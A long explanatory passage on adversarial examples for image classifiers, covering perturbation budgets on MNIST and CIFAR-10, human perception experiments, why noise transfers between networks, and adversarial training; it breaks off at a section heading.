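Reaching a random target takes about 12 times as much noise on MNIST as on CIFAR-10, and about 27 times as much as on ImageNet. Carlini and Wagner observe that their attacks work better as the classification task gets harder. Their CIFAR-10 network classified only 80 percent of unaltered photographs correctly. Clipping to the valid range also restricts noise more on digits than on photographs, because most MNIST pixels are already at 0 or 1. But in the earlier linear example, clipping only doubled the ε that the attacker needed, so clipping probably explains only a small part of the twelvefold difference.

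The usual budgets reflect this gap. Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 8 grey levels, or 8/255 ≈ 0.031, for CIFAR-10. They released the code for networks trained to resist noise of these sizes and publicly challenged other researchers to break them. Accuracies measured at different budgets are hard to compare, so anyone comparing a new attack or defence with theirs had reason to use the same budgets.

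Mądry and colleagues do not base either number on measurements of what people can see. Both are still practical for testing defences, because they exceed the average noise that Carlini and Wagner needed to reach the hardest target, which was 0.23 on MNIST and 0.019 on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network classifies few images correctly under attack at these budgets, so a defence that works is easy to recognise. Before Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network to resist noise, a single sign step at 0.3 cut its accuracy from 99.2 to 6.4 percent. On digits, 0.3 is also well below the 0.5 at which the task becomes impossible.

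Yadav and colleagues used other settings. They trained their resistant networks with a budget of 24/255, or about 0.094, on QMNIST, a reconstruction of MNIST. They used 16/255 on KMNIST and 8/255 on FashionMNIST, which contains pictures of clothing in the same 28 by 28 grey format. The difference matters when comparing results on digits, because at 0.094 the undefended network of Hummel and colleagues would still have read about three quarters of the digits correctly under PGD, compared with fewer than one in 200 at 0.3.

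## Do people still see the original digit?

The classifier's new label is a mistake only if people would still give the altered image its original label. A person may not see the noise, may see it but still read the digit correctly, or may find the digit ambiguous or take it for another one. Researchers have sometimes treated correct readings as evidence that people cannot see the noise.

People can usually see the noise on MNIST images but still read the digit. An attacker needs noise of about 0.16 on average to reach a random target label, which is noticeable on at least some images. At 0.3, most digits stay readable, but a person who deliberately edits the pixels can turn about a quarter of them into other digits. At 0.4, that share rises to almost nine in ten.

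### Early judgements by eye

Goodfellow and colleagues gave a reason to expect digits to stay readable when noise changes each pixel by at most 0.25. Nearly all MNIST pixels are either blank (0) or full ink (1), so this noise leaves the blank ones at 0.25 or below and the inked ones at 0.75 or above. The researchers also said that people read such images without difficulty, but they reported no experiment testing this.

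Carlini and Wagner inspected their own altered digits. When they limited how much any one pixel could change, they noticed only a few of the changes. When they limited the number of changed pixels instead, the changes were easy to see. These are the impressions of two researchers. A careful viewer would probably notice noise of 0.16 on a plain background if the original were alongside.

### Asking people to read altered digits

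Papernot and colleagues tested 349 people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. The participants saw original digits and digits altered by the saliency-map attack, which sets a few chosen pixels to full ink. For each image, they said whether it was a digit and, if so, which one.

People correctly read 95.3 percent of the unaltered digits, 90 percent of those in which the attack had changed less than 14.29 percent of the pixels (112 of 784), and 71 percent of those in which it had changed more. Most successful attacks stayed well below this threshold, changing 32 pixels on average. A further test varied how much each chosen pixel changed, and people read the digits about as well as unaltered ones when no pixel changed by more than 0.7. This limit is far above a budget of 0.3, but the attack leaves most pixels unchanged.

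Papernot and colleagues concluded that people "cannot perceive the perturbation". Their questions could not show this, because a person can read a 3 correctly while seeing black specks all around it.

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people get any information from the specks. They showed 200 people 100 digits altered by the same attack and asked which digit, other than the original, the machine had mistaken each one for. 89 percent of the people did better than chance, and the group did better than chance on 73 percent of the images, so people must have got some information from the noise.

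The effect was small, however. The 89 percent includes everyone who beat chance, even by one guess. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that people chose the machine's digit 16 percent of the time on average, compared with the 11 percent expected from guessing among nine digits.

Even this slight success may depend on the attack. When Papernot and colleagues ran their attack on a blank image, the specks formed a recognisable digit for the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5. Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with attacks that need less noise, and none of their ten digits was recognisable.

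### Can faint noise sway people's judgement?

Noise that doesn't change the label people give an image might still bias them slightly towards the attacker's target. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, found this effect when people had little time to look. They used noise that transfers strongly between vision models, so it also fools models it was not made for.

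Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, began with a similar test. They briefly showed 38 people photographs with noise of up to 32 grey levels and asked them to choose between the true class and the attacker's target. People made more errors than when the researchers turned the same noise upside down before adding it. But noise this large might hide the parts of a photograph that people use to tell a cat from a dog.

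Three larger experiments, each with almost 400 people, avoided this problem by using weaker noise and no time limit. In one of them, people saw two copies of the same photograph, with noise aimed at a different wrong class in each. They had to say, for example, which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. The copies differed only in their noise, so any consistent preference had to come from the noise.

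With noise of only 2 grey levels, people choosing between two nearly identical pictures picked the one that the noise favoured on 52 percent of trials, where chance is 50 percent. A neural network that was not used to make the noise did so on 85.3 percent. The effect on people grew with the size of the noise, but even at 16 levels they made few errors when asked only to name what an altered photograph showed.

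These experiments used photographs, so they do not show how strongly people respond to noise on digits. Zhou and Firestone's test is the nearest equivalent for MNIST, and the noise only slightly drew people towards the target label there too.

### Turning one digit into another within the budget

People disagree about some handwritten digits. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated digits that lie between two labels, for instance by steering an image so that one network classified it as a 3 and another as a 7. They kept the answers of 246 people to 19,943 such images, and more than half of the images drew differing answers. A network's uncertainty was a poor predictor of which images people disagreed about. For one ordinary network, the correlation between its uncertainty and people's disagreement was 0.08, and it rose to 0.74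 only after the researchers trained the network on people's answers. They did not require the images to stay close to any real digit, so the experiment does not show whether a change of bounded size can also make people disagree.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that a small change can make people read a different digit while the network keeps its old label. This reverses the usual attack. They call these images invariance-based adversarial examples because the network's answer stays the same when it should change.

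Their program uses no network. To alter a 3, it takes training images of another digit and rotates, shifts and resizes them slightly to find the version closest to the 3. It then moves every pixel of the 3 towards that version by up to ε. With a budget of ε = 0.3, a full-ink stroke of the 3 that isn't in the new digit fades to 0.7, and a stroke of the new digit that isn't in the 3 appears on the blank background at 0.3. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand, in an editor that enforced the budget.

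Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70 percent of the labellers chose the same new digit.

| How the image was changed | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| By the program | 21% | 37% |
| By hand | 26% | 88% |

Every labeller gave the same answer for 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, so careless reading cannot explain these results. The steep rise for the images edited by hand probably happens because the contrast between old and new strokes shrinks. When the limit on the change is 0.3, an old stroke is much darker than a new one (0.7 against 0.3), but at 0.4 the values are 0.6 and 0.4.

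The figure of 21 percent may be somewhat high. An earlier version of the study, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, also lists 21 percent in a table, but according to its text, people agreed on a new digit for 14 of the 100 images and on the original for 74. The 21 percent may include images for which the new digit got the most votes but less than 70 percent of them. All these percentages may also understate how many digits can be changed, since a better program or a more skilful editor might change more. At 0.4, the program clearly missed many changes that a person could find.

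The results also do not measure how often people misread ordinary adversarial noise at 0.3. That noise is computed to change the network's label, so there is no particular reason to expect it to form the strokes of another digit.

### What this means for robust networks

A network that resists every change within the budget must also resist changes that turn a 3 into a 5. Tramèr and colleagues tested several networks on the program's successful images, counting an answer as correct if it matched the new digit that people saw. At a budget of 0.3, an ordinary network was correct on 33 percent of these images, while a network trained with PGD to resist noise of that size was correct on none.

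This comparison uses only 21 images, and in the earlier version of the study the ordinary network was also wrong on all of them. A second experiment supports the pattern better. The researchers trained networks to resist noise of different sizes, up to 0.4. The larger the noise a network was trained to resist, the less often it agreed with people about the changed digits.

The clearest case is a network whose designers had proved that, for at least 87 percent of the MNIST test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel alters its correct label. On the program's 100 images at that limit, including those that still looked like the original, the network gave the original label 96 percent of the time but agreed with people only 63 percent of the time. On the images edited by hand, it agreed with people 12 percent of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the network's label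 stays the same, and for many of these images the original label is no longer right.

This affects how to read a robust accuracy at 0.3 or 0.4, because the usual calculation counts the original label as correct for every image within the budget. A classifier that always agreed with people would be marked wrong whenever a change within the budget made people see a different digit. Judging by the images edited by hand, its robust accuracy could be at most about 74 percent at 0.3 and 12 percent at 0.4.

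The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist noise still had 90.4 percent accuracy at a noise bound of 0.3, after an attack with 20 random starts. If the estimated limit of 74 percent is roughly right, the network must keep its old label for some images that people would read as another digit. The estimate uses only 50 edited images, so the limit could plausibly be between 60 and 84 percent, but even 84 percent is below 90.4. A score near 100 percent at 0.3 is therefore not a sensible goal, and a high score at 0.4 is a sign that the network's label stays the same when it should change.

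Such a network can still do well on the ordinary test set, because MNIST contains only centred, upright, nearly black-and-white digits. Few of them have faint grey strokes that determine which digit it is, so a network loses little by ignoring such strokes. It can also rely on features that have little to do with a digit's shape. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of counting the pixels darker than mid-grey, which helps identify the 8s in MNIST and still works under noise of 0.4. They rotated and shifted the digits during training to discourage such shortcuts. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, though those trained against large noise still did worse than an undefended one.

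### Is a limit on pixel changes the right test?

One objection to norm limits is that they do not measure how similar two images look. In Papernot and colleagues' study, people read nine in ten digits correctly with up to 112 pixels changed. Tramèr and colleagues needed to change only about 26 pixels to turn 55 percent of their test digits into other digits, because they put the changes where a stroke begins or ends. Conversely, moving a digit one pixel to the side can change pixels along its edges by almost the full range, yet nobody would read the digit differently.

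The same happens with photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple. They then added random noise with the same L2 norm as that change to the original photograph, and the noise was practically invisible.

A better measure of distance would help, but a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Suppose a measure always placed an image of a digit closer to every other image of that digit than to any image of a different digit. One could then store a single example of each digit and correctly label any new image by finding the nearest example.

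In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) studied large changes that make an image unreadable to people while the network keeps its original label. On small colour photographs, five people recognised only 8 percent of the most heavily altered images, although the network labelled all of them correctly. Training the network to resist small noise did not prevent this. For MNIST, Borji used a second network in place of human readers, and it recognised 94 percent of the digits after the largest changes. This suggests the digits remained readable, but the evidence is weak because networks and people often disagree about altered images.

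*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) raises a second objection, that real attackers do not work under such limits. Someone who wants a machine to misread the amount on a cheque can write the digit in an odd style, tilt it or add a stray mark. People must still accept the image as a 3, but it does not have to lie within 0.3 of a particular earlier image. The attacker also could not easily set 784 pixels to exact values before a scanner reads the paper.

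The main argument for norm limits is that they set a precise minimum requirement. Anyone can check whether an image is within the limit, different groups can run the same test, and a limit stated as a formula makes proofs possible. If a network changes its answer while every reader still sees a 3, the network has a fault, even if no real attacker would exploit it. Jacobsen and colleagues, who criticise the reliance on norms, still call this kind of robustness "a useful benchmark task". However, a network that passes the test may still misread a digit that an attacker has tilted.

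This defence works only if the budget is too small to change the digit. A budget of 0.4 is large enough to change most digits, and 0.3 is large enough to change a substantial minority. Tramèr and colleagues did not test readers at 0.1, but at that budget a new stroke on a blank background could be no darker than 0.1, while the original ink would still be at least 0.9. A change of digit therefore seems unlikely except in the most ambiguous images. Jacobsen and colleagues also found some pairs of digits easier to turn into each other than others, so a single budget may be too large for one image and needlessly small for another.

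Tramèr and colleagues found that networks trained to resist even small amounts of noise, less than 0.1, missed more genuine changes of digit than undefended networks did.

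## Why do trained networks have this weakness?

The linear calculation shows how small changes to many pixels add up, but not why training produces weights that make this so easy. Any explanation also has to account for transfer, where noise made for one network can also fool another. If each network's weak spots were accidents of its own training, noise fitted to one network should have little effect on another.

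### Noise made for one network often fools another

Szegedy and colleagues measured how well adversarial noise transfers among six MNIST classifiers. Three were linear, trained with a weak, medium or strong penalty on large weights. Two were networks with two hidden layers, one with 100 units per layer and the other with 200. The last used the hidden units of an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input. For each classifier, they searched for small noise that made it misread each training image, then tested the other five on the altered images.

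The table shows the percentage of images that each classifier misread. The last column gives the root-mean-square change per pixel.

| Noise made for | Linear, weak | Linear, medium | Linear, strong | 100 units | 200 units | Autoencoder | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak penalty | 100 | 11.7 | 22.7 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium penalty | 87.1 | 100 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 | 0.10 |
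| Linear, strong penalty | 71.9 | 76.2 | 100 | 48.1 | 47.0 | 34.4 | 0.14 |
| 100 units | 28.9 | 13.7 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2.0 | 0.058 |
| 200 units | 38.2 | 14.0 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder | 23.4 | 16.0 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 | 0.086 |
| Random noise | 5.0 | 10.1 | 18.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.10 |

Error rates on the other classifiers range from 2 to 87.1 percent, but some of these errors are not due to transfer. The linear classifier with the strong penalty misclassifies 18.3 percent of images under random noise, so its error rate of 21 to 25 percent on fitted noise is little evidence of transfer. The two networks with hidden layers are a better test because they misclassify no images under random noise of 0.10. Smaller noise fitted to the 200-unit network made the 100-unit network misclassify 20.3 percent of images.

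Searching for the smallest noise also reduces transfer between networks, because the search stops just past the first network's boundary between two labels, and another network's boundary may lie slightly further away. Szegedy and colleagues tested this with networks trained on separate halves of the MNIST training set. Noise of about 0.06 made for a network trained on one half caused an error rate of 5.9 percent in a network of the same design trained on the other half, compared with 2.4 percent for random noise. Scaling the same noise up to 0.1 raised the error rate to 43 percent, compared with 2.7 percent for random noise. The two networks shared no training images, so their common weakness must come from their design or from something that all handwritten digits have in common.

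### Does the chosen label carry over too?

Those figures count any wrong label. In *UPSET and ANGRI*, Sarkar, Mahbub and colleagues (2017) also recorded how often the attacker's chosen label carried over. They used a small convolutional network, a larger one of similar design, and a fully connected network. They trained further networks to produce the noise. ANGRI takes an image and a target digit and returns an altered image. UPSET takes only the target digit, so it produces one noise pattern per digit, which the attacker adds to every image. A penalty discourages large noise, but there is no limit on the change to a single pixel, so the results do not correspond to any particular ε.

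In each cell, the first number is how often the network gave the chosen label, and the second is how often it gave any wrong label.

| Noise made for | Tested on | UPSET (one pattern per target) | ANGRI (fitted to each image) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | itself | 70.5% / 73.0% | 74.7% / 79.9% |
| Small convolutional | larger convolutional | 67.5% / 68.7% | 50.8% / 57.3% |
| Small convolutional | fully connected | 9.6% / 14.5% | 3.1% / 7.9% |
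| Fully connected | itself | 56.3% / 59.7% | 53.9% / 61.0% |
| Fully connected | small convolutional | 1.5% / 3.4% | 2.2% / 4.9% |

When noise made for one convolutional network was tested on the other, most errors gave the chosen label. When the two networks were of different types, the chosen label appeared on only 1.5 to 9.6 percent of images and made up roughly two fifths to two thirds of the errors. If the noise had caused errors at random, that share would have been about one ninth. The noise therefore pushed the second network towards the chosen label, but seldom far enough to produce it.

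UPSET did about as well as ANGRI although it does not take the image as input. Its patterns also transferred better from the small convolutional network to the other two, perhaps because a pattern that must work on thousands of digits cannot depend on the details of one. The linear account predicts patterns that work across images, since the same noise lowers a linear classifier's margin equally for every 3. However, the noise rarely made a classifier label an image 0 or 1, and when Sarkar and colleagues raised the penalty on noise, UPSET stopped producing patterns for those two digits.

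Two networks can share a weakness even when noise transfers poorly between them. When Sarkar and colleagues trained UPSET against the small convolutional network and the fully connected one together, its patterns produced the chosen label on 55.4 and 49.3 percent of images respectively. Some noise therefore fools both networks, but an attacker who uses only one of them usually finds other noise.

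### Patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people

Adversarial noise may transfer between networks because they learn the same faint patterns from the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that these patterns do predict the label, although people do not notice them. Training rewards a network only for accuracy, so it uses any pattern that helps.

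They define a feature as a function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) over all images is positive. It is robustly useful if the average of the worst case,

min over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ),

is also positive. A useful feature that fails this second test is a non-robust feature. In the earlier toy example of images with one bright line, the slight difference in overall brightness is non-robust, while the direction of the line is robust.

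To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images that looked mislabelled:

1. They took each training photograph in CIFAR-10 and picked a target class at random.
2. They added small noise that made an ordinary network give the target label.
3. They stored the altered photograph with the target as its label, so that a picture of a dog might carry the label "ship".
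4. They trained a new network from scratch on these pairs and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

The new network classified 63.3 percent of the test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3 percent after normal training and about 10 percent for guessing. What people see in the training pictures had almost no connection with the labels, so the network must have learned mainly from the noise. What it learned also worked on photographs without added noise.

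A second version made the task harder by always moving each class to the same target, for example from dog to frog. A network that learned to recognise dogs by their visible shape would label every real dog a frog. Accuracy on the unaltered test set was still 43.7 percent. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the first and second versions gave 87.9 and 64.4 percent.

This account explains transfer, because networks trained on similar data should pick up similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered photographs from the second version. The designs that learned most from these photographs were also fooled most often by the original network's noise.

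They also tried to remove the non-robust features. They changed the pixels of an unrelated photograph until a network trained to resist noise responded to it much as it did to a chosen training image. They then gave the altered photograph the training image's label and trained an ordinary network on a set of such pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) replicated this method. The resulting network kept 42.2 percent accuracy under noise of 3/255, compared with 3.7 percent for a network trained on the original photographs. At the usual budget of 8/255, it kept only 2.0 percent. The choice of training images can therefore reduce the weakness, but this method removed little of it at the usual budget.

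### Noise from which a network learns almost nothing

The relabelling experiment shows only that some adversarial noise contains useful features. Crawford and colleagues built a counterexample to the claim that all of it does, using a method Preetum Nakkiran proposed in 2019. They searched for noise that made one network give the target label while four others, trained in the same way from different random starts, still gave the true label. When they repeated the relabelling experiment with this noise, accuracy on unaltered photographs was close to guessing, at 11.3 percent with random targets and 7.8 percent with fixed ones. Their replication with ordinary noise had given 62.0 and 33.4 percent.

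The non-transferring noise was also fragile. Slightly cropping, turning or recolouring the altered photographs made the attacked network go back to the original label in 85.7 percent of cases. Ordinary adversarial photographs kept the target label 95.1 percent of the time under the same changes. Crawford and colleagues call noise that exploits a quirk of one network, rather than a pattern in the data, "adversarial bugs".

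These bugs are rarer at larger budgets. The measure compares the other four networks' reaction to the noise with the difference in their responses to real photographs of the two classes. At a budget of 3/255, the reaction was less than a tenth of that difference for 39.6 percent of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. At 8/255, this share fell to 0.2 percent. Larger budgets apparently let the attack reach features that all the networks use. The pattern was similar for photographed house numbers, the closest images to handwritten digits in this evidence.

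Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial noise exploits bugs in a network rather than useful features. They claim that useful non-robust features would keep networks vulnerable even if every bug disappeared. The experiments support this for photographs, but they don't explain how a network stores a feature or why such a small change to the image can alter it.

### More features than dimensions

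A second explanation concerns how the network represents features internally. A hidden layer with m units can keep at most m features completely separate, by giving each its own direction at right angles to all the others. A network may have a use for many more features than that. If only a few are present in any one image, it can give the features slightly overlapping directions and still tell them apart most of the time. Researchers call this superposition. The overlap causes interference, where activating one feature also partly activates or suppresses others.

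Interference can raise the target's logit and lower the true class's logit at the same time. Suppose, as an invented example, that a layer has two units but must carry evidence for three digits. The network uses the direction (1, 0) for 3, (0, 1) for 7 and (−0.6, 0.8) for 8. The layer's activity is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the evidence for its digit. A digit's logit is the dot product of this activity with the digit's direction. If the true class is 3 and the target is 7, each unit of evidence for 8 therefore adds 0.8 to the target's logit and subtracts 0.6 from the true class's logit.

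The attacker may change each piece of evidence by 0.06, and the target is 7.

| Digit | Evidence before | Logit before | Evidence after | Logit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.904 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.908 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.184 |

After the attack, the image still contains more evidence for 3 than for 7, but the network labels it 7. The margin has fallen by 0.204, and 0.084 of that comes from the faint evidence for 8, which is unrelated to either digit. With three units and three directions at right angles, the same noise would lower the margin by just 0.12, and the label would change only once the image contained as much evidence for 7 as for 3.

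Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, proved the general rule for a linear network of this kind. If W is the matrix that turns the inputs into the layer's activity, and w_t and w_y are the directions of the target and the true class, the best noise of a given L2 length is proportional to

Wᵀ(w_t − w_y)

Each input changes in proportion to how strongly its direction points towards the target class and away from the true class. A linear classifier follows the same rule, but here the way the layer packs its features together determines the weight differences.

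They tested the rule on small artificial networks whose inputs are pieces of evidence and whose correct label is the class with the most evidence. PGD found noise very close to the prediction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions (1 means the same direction). When the layer had as many units as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed, because any noise that changed the network's answer also changed the correct answer.

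Results from the artificial networks also suggest why attacks transfer from one network to another. When evidence for different classes occurred independently, networks trained from different random starts arranged their directions differently, and only 5 percent of attacks transferred. The networks learned nearly the same arrangement when evidence for certain classes tended to occur together, and 98 percent of attacks transferred.

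### How far does interference reach in real networks?

The evidence is weaker for photographs. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the logits, then checked whether noise aimed at one class also moved the logits of uninvolved classes as expected from the overlaps. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two units for ten CIFAR-10 classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten units. A strong penalty on large weights raised it to 0.79 even without a narrow layer, because the network's activity then varied in only about six directions.

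Many digit classifiers have 100 or more units before their ten logits, so the ten classes don't have to overlap there. Features in earlier layers may still interfere, but Stevinson and colleagues tested only the last layer before the logits. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial noise to exist, but not that it is necessary. Results on MNIST show that it isn't necessary, since Goodfellow and colleagues fooled a linear classifier on almost every digit even though it has no hidden layer in which features could share units.

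Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the main cause. They trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Making features rarer in the training data led the networks to pack more features into the same units, and the same amount of noise then damaged the reconstruction more. The damage dipped where the networks stored features in opposite pairs, so the arrangement of features matters as well as their number. Training the networks to resist noise made them pack in fewer features.

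Gorton and Lewis could test only this last effect on real networks, because nobody can directly set the amount of superposition in one. They measured it indirectly with sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features. On ImageNet, the activity of networks trained to resist noise was easier to rebuild. This fits their account, but the activity could also have become simpler in some other way. They acknowledge that they cannot say how much of the weakness in real networks comes from superposition.

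### Does every image lie close to every class?

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) consider all the images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They sample these images by starting from random pixels and following the gradient until the class has a probability above 0.9. For an ordinary network, the images sampled for the class "cat" still look like noise to people.

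They then estimate in how many directions these samples vary. If λ₁ to λ_D are the variances along the D main directions, the estimate is

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

This estimate equals 1 if all the variation lies along one direction, and D if it is spread evenly over all D directions. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so D is 3,072. The estimate was about 3,060 for an ordinary network, but about 10 for real photographs of a single class. A second method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs.

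If each class's region extends in nearly every direction, few images are far from it, so a small change should move any image into any class. Salvatore and colleagues modelled such a region as a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random among images of D pixels. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid includes the term (D − d)/6, because each dimension the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. As d rises to 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50.

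That still leaves a distance of about 7, whereas the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 allows noise with an L2 norm of at most 1.7, so the model predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. Real networks followed the same trend. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those that resisted noise better had regions with fewer dimensions, down to about 250, and these regions lay further from random images. ImageNet networks gave similar results.

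The comparison with people is weaker than these numbers make it look. The estimate of 10 or 20 dimensions covers only the photographs that exist, not all the pictures people would accept. People still read a 3 after faint changes to any of its 784 pixels, so the set of images they would call a 3 also extends at least a short distance in every direction.

The sampling method also makes cause and effect hard to separate. The random starting images already vary equally in all 3,072 directions. If small changes are enough to make a network confidently classify them as cats, the final images will still vary in nearly all those directions. The high dimension could then be a result of the weakness rather than its cause. Salvatore and colleagues did not directly change the dimension of a real network's regions to test whether its resistance to noise changed as well.

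### Small noise also works on untrained networks

Mathematicians have shown that some networks have this weakness before any training. The strongest result for convolutional networks comes from Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. "Most" refers to networks with randomly drawn weights, under these assumptions:

- the weights are independent Gaussian random numbers, scaled as programmers commonly scale them at the start of training;
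- the number of layers is fixed, and the number of channels (values per image position) does not grow too much from one layer to the next;
- the activation function is smooth, which excludes the ReLU but includes smooth versions of it;
- the network chooses between two classes by the sign of a single output;
- the image has enough positions, and no input value is larger than 1 in size.

For any such image, with a probability of at least 0.95 over the random weights, a single gradient step changes the label. The length of that step, measured in L2, does not grow with the size of the image. If most of the image's n input values are not close to 0, its own length ‖x‖ grows with √n, so the noise has a length of order

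‖x‖ / √n

With 100 times as many input values, the noise can be ten times smaller relative to the image. No general result could guarantee success with much less noise, because fooling even a random linear classifier takes about this much.

The main argument has three parts. With high probability, the output at the original image is at most some constant a in size, and its gradient there has a length of at least C. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3. Moving that far along the gradient therefore changes the output by at least

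(2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3

This is more than a, so the sign flips. Daniely and Mehalel then show that a single step of constant length is also enough.

The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so it cannot be used to calculate how much noise a digit needs. It also allows altered pixels to fall outside the valid range. The bound relative to the image's length does not apply to MNIST on the usual scale, because most pixels are exactly 0. It could apply on a scale from −1 to 1, where a blank pixel is −1.

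The argument may also not hold after training. Sotoudeh and Thakur measured gradient changes in a trained MNIST network that were far above the one-third allowed by the proof. The theorem still shows that a convolutional design gives no protection by itself, so any resistance has to come from training. It does not explain transfer, because two networks with independent random weights have unrelated gradients, and noise made for one would be close to random noise for the other.

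### Which accounts fit together?

The accounts differ mainly over which cause matters most. Non-robust features are patterns in the data, and superposition is a way for a network to store the patterns it has learned, so both can contribute to the same attack. Gorton and Lewis explain the relabelling experiment by proposing that the noise activates many useful features that interfere with one another, and that a new network can learn from these features. Interference might also produce some adversarial bugs, though nobody has tested this link, because noise that exploits one network's arrangement of features should fail on a network with a different arrangement.

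Ilyas and colleagues hold that whether a feature is fragile depends on the data and on the kind of noise allowed. Stevinson and colleagues disagree, arguing that the same feature can be safe in one network and fragile in another, depending on which directions it overlaps with. The dimension account is compatible with either view, because it describes the regions a network ends up with, whatever produced them.

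| Account | Where researchers tested it | Why noise would transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features | photographs, including house numbers | networks learn the same patterns |
| Interference | artificial networks and photographs | similar data lead to similar arrangements |
| High-dimensional regions | photographs | no specific reason |
| Random weights | proof only, for untrained networks | no reason |

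None of these works tested its account on MNIST. The direct evidence on handwritten digits comes from the transfer results and the experiments on the linear account. Transfer between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST is consistent with both the non-robust features and interference accounts, since both halves contain the same kinds of strokes. It is evidence against the idea that the weakness comes only from chance differences between networks.

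Repeating the relabelling experiment on MNIST would take little compute, but the result could be harder to interpret than for photographs. If the noise roughly follows the difference between average digits, as Tanay and Griffin thought it did for linear classifiers, a network trained on the altered digits might learn faint versions of real strokes, which people could recognise too. Setting a small limit on the noise, such as 0.1, and checking whether people can guess the target from it would help to show whether the network had learned these strokes or patterns that people can't recognise.

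## Can a network be trained to resist the noise?

Adversarial training can remove most of this weakness on handwritten digits, but only for noise of roughly the kind and size used in training. The method computes noise against the network throughout training and adjusts the network to give the altered images their original labels. At ε = 0.3, PGD makes an ordinary MNIST network misclassify nearly every digit, while a network trained on such noise still classifies about nine in ten correctly.

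### A minimum over weights of a maximum over noise

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the largest loss that any allowed noise can cause:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is an untargeted attack on one image, with the weights fixed. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. If the cross-entropy loss is below log 2 (about 0.69), the network gives the true label a probability above one half. So if the maximum loss for an image is below log 2, no allowed noise can make the network mislabel it, whatever the attacker's target.

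On MNIST, one training step goes as follows:

1. The program takes a small batch of training images and their true labels.
2. With the weights fixed, it runs untargeted PGD on each image from a random start, with the usual budget of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01.
3. It computes the loss of the altered images with their original labels, and the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights.
4. It moves the weights slightly to lower the loss and discards the altered images.

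When the same image comes up again, the weights have changed, so the program computes new noise from a new random start. Computing the noise makes training slow, because each update takes 41 gradient computations instead of one.

Step 3 treats the noise as fixed, although the most damaging noise depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, from optimization, justifies this shortcut if the loss is smooth and the noise maximizes it. Under those conditions, moving the weights against the gradient at that noise also lowers the maximum loss. Neither condition holds exactly, because ReLUs put kinks in the loss and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues argue that the shortcut works anyway, since the loss on altered images fell steadily during training.

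A linear classifier with two classes needs no search. If the labels are y = +1 and y = −1 and we ignore the valid pixel range, noise can lower y(w·x + b) by at most ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' sizes. The largest loss is therefore

log(1 + exp(−(y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁)))

Goodfellow and colleagues compare adversarial training with L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. Weight decay keeps pushing the weights towards zero however well the classifier does, but in adversarial training this pressure fades once the classifier's lead is much larger than the noise can remove.

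### Training on single sign steps

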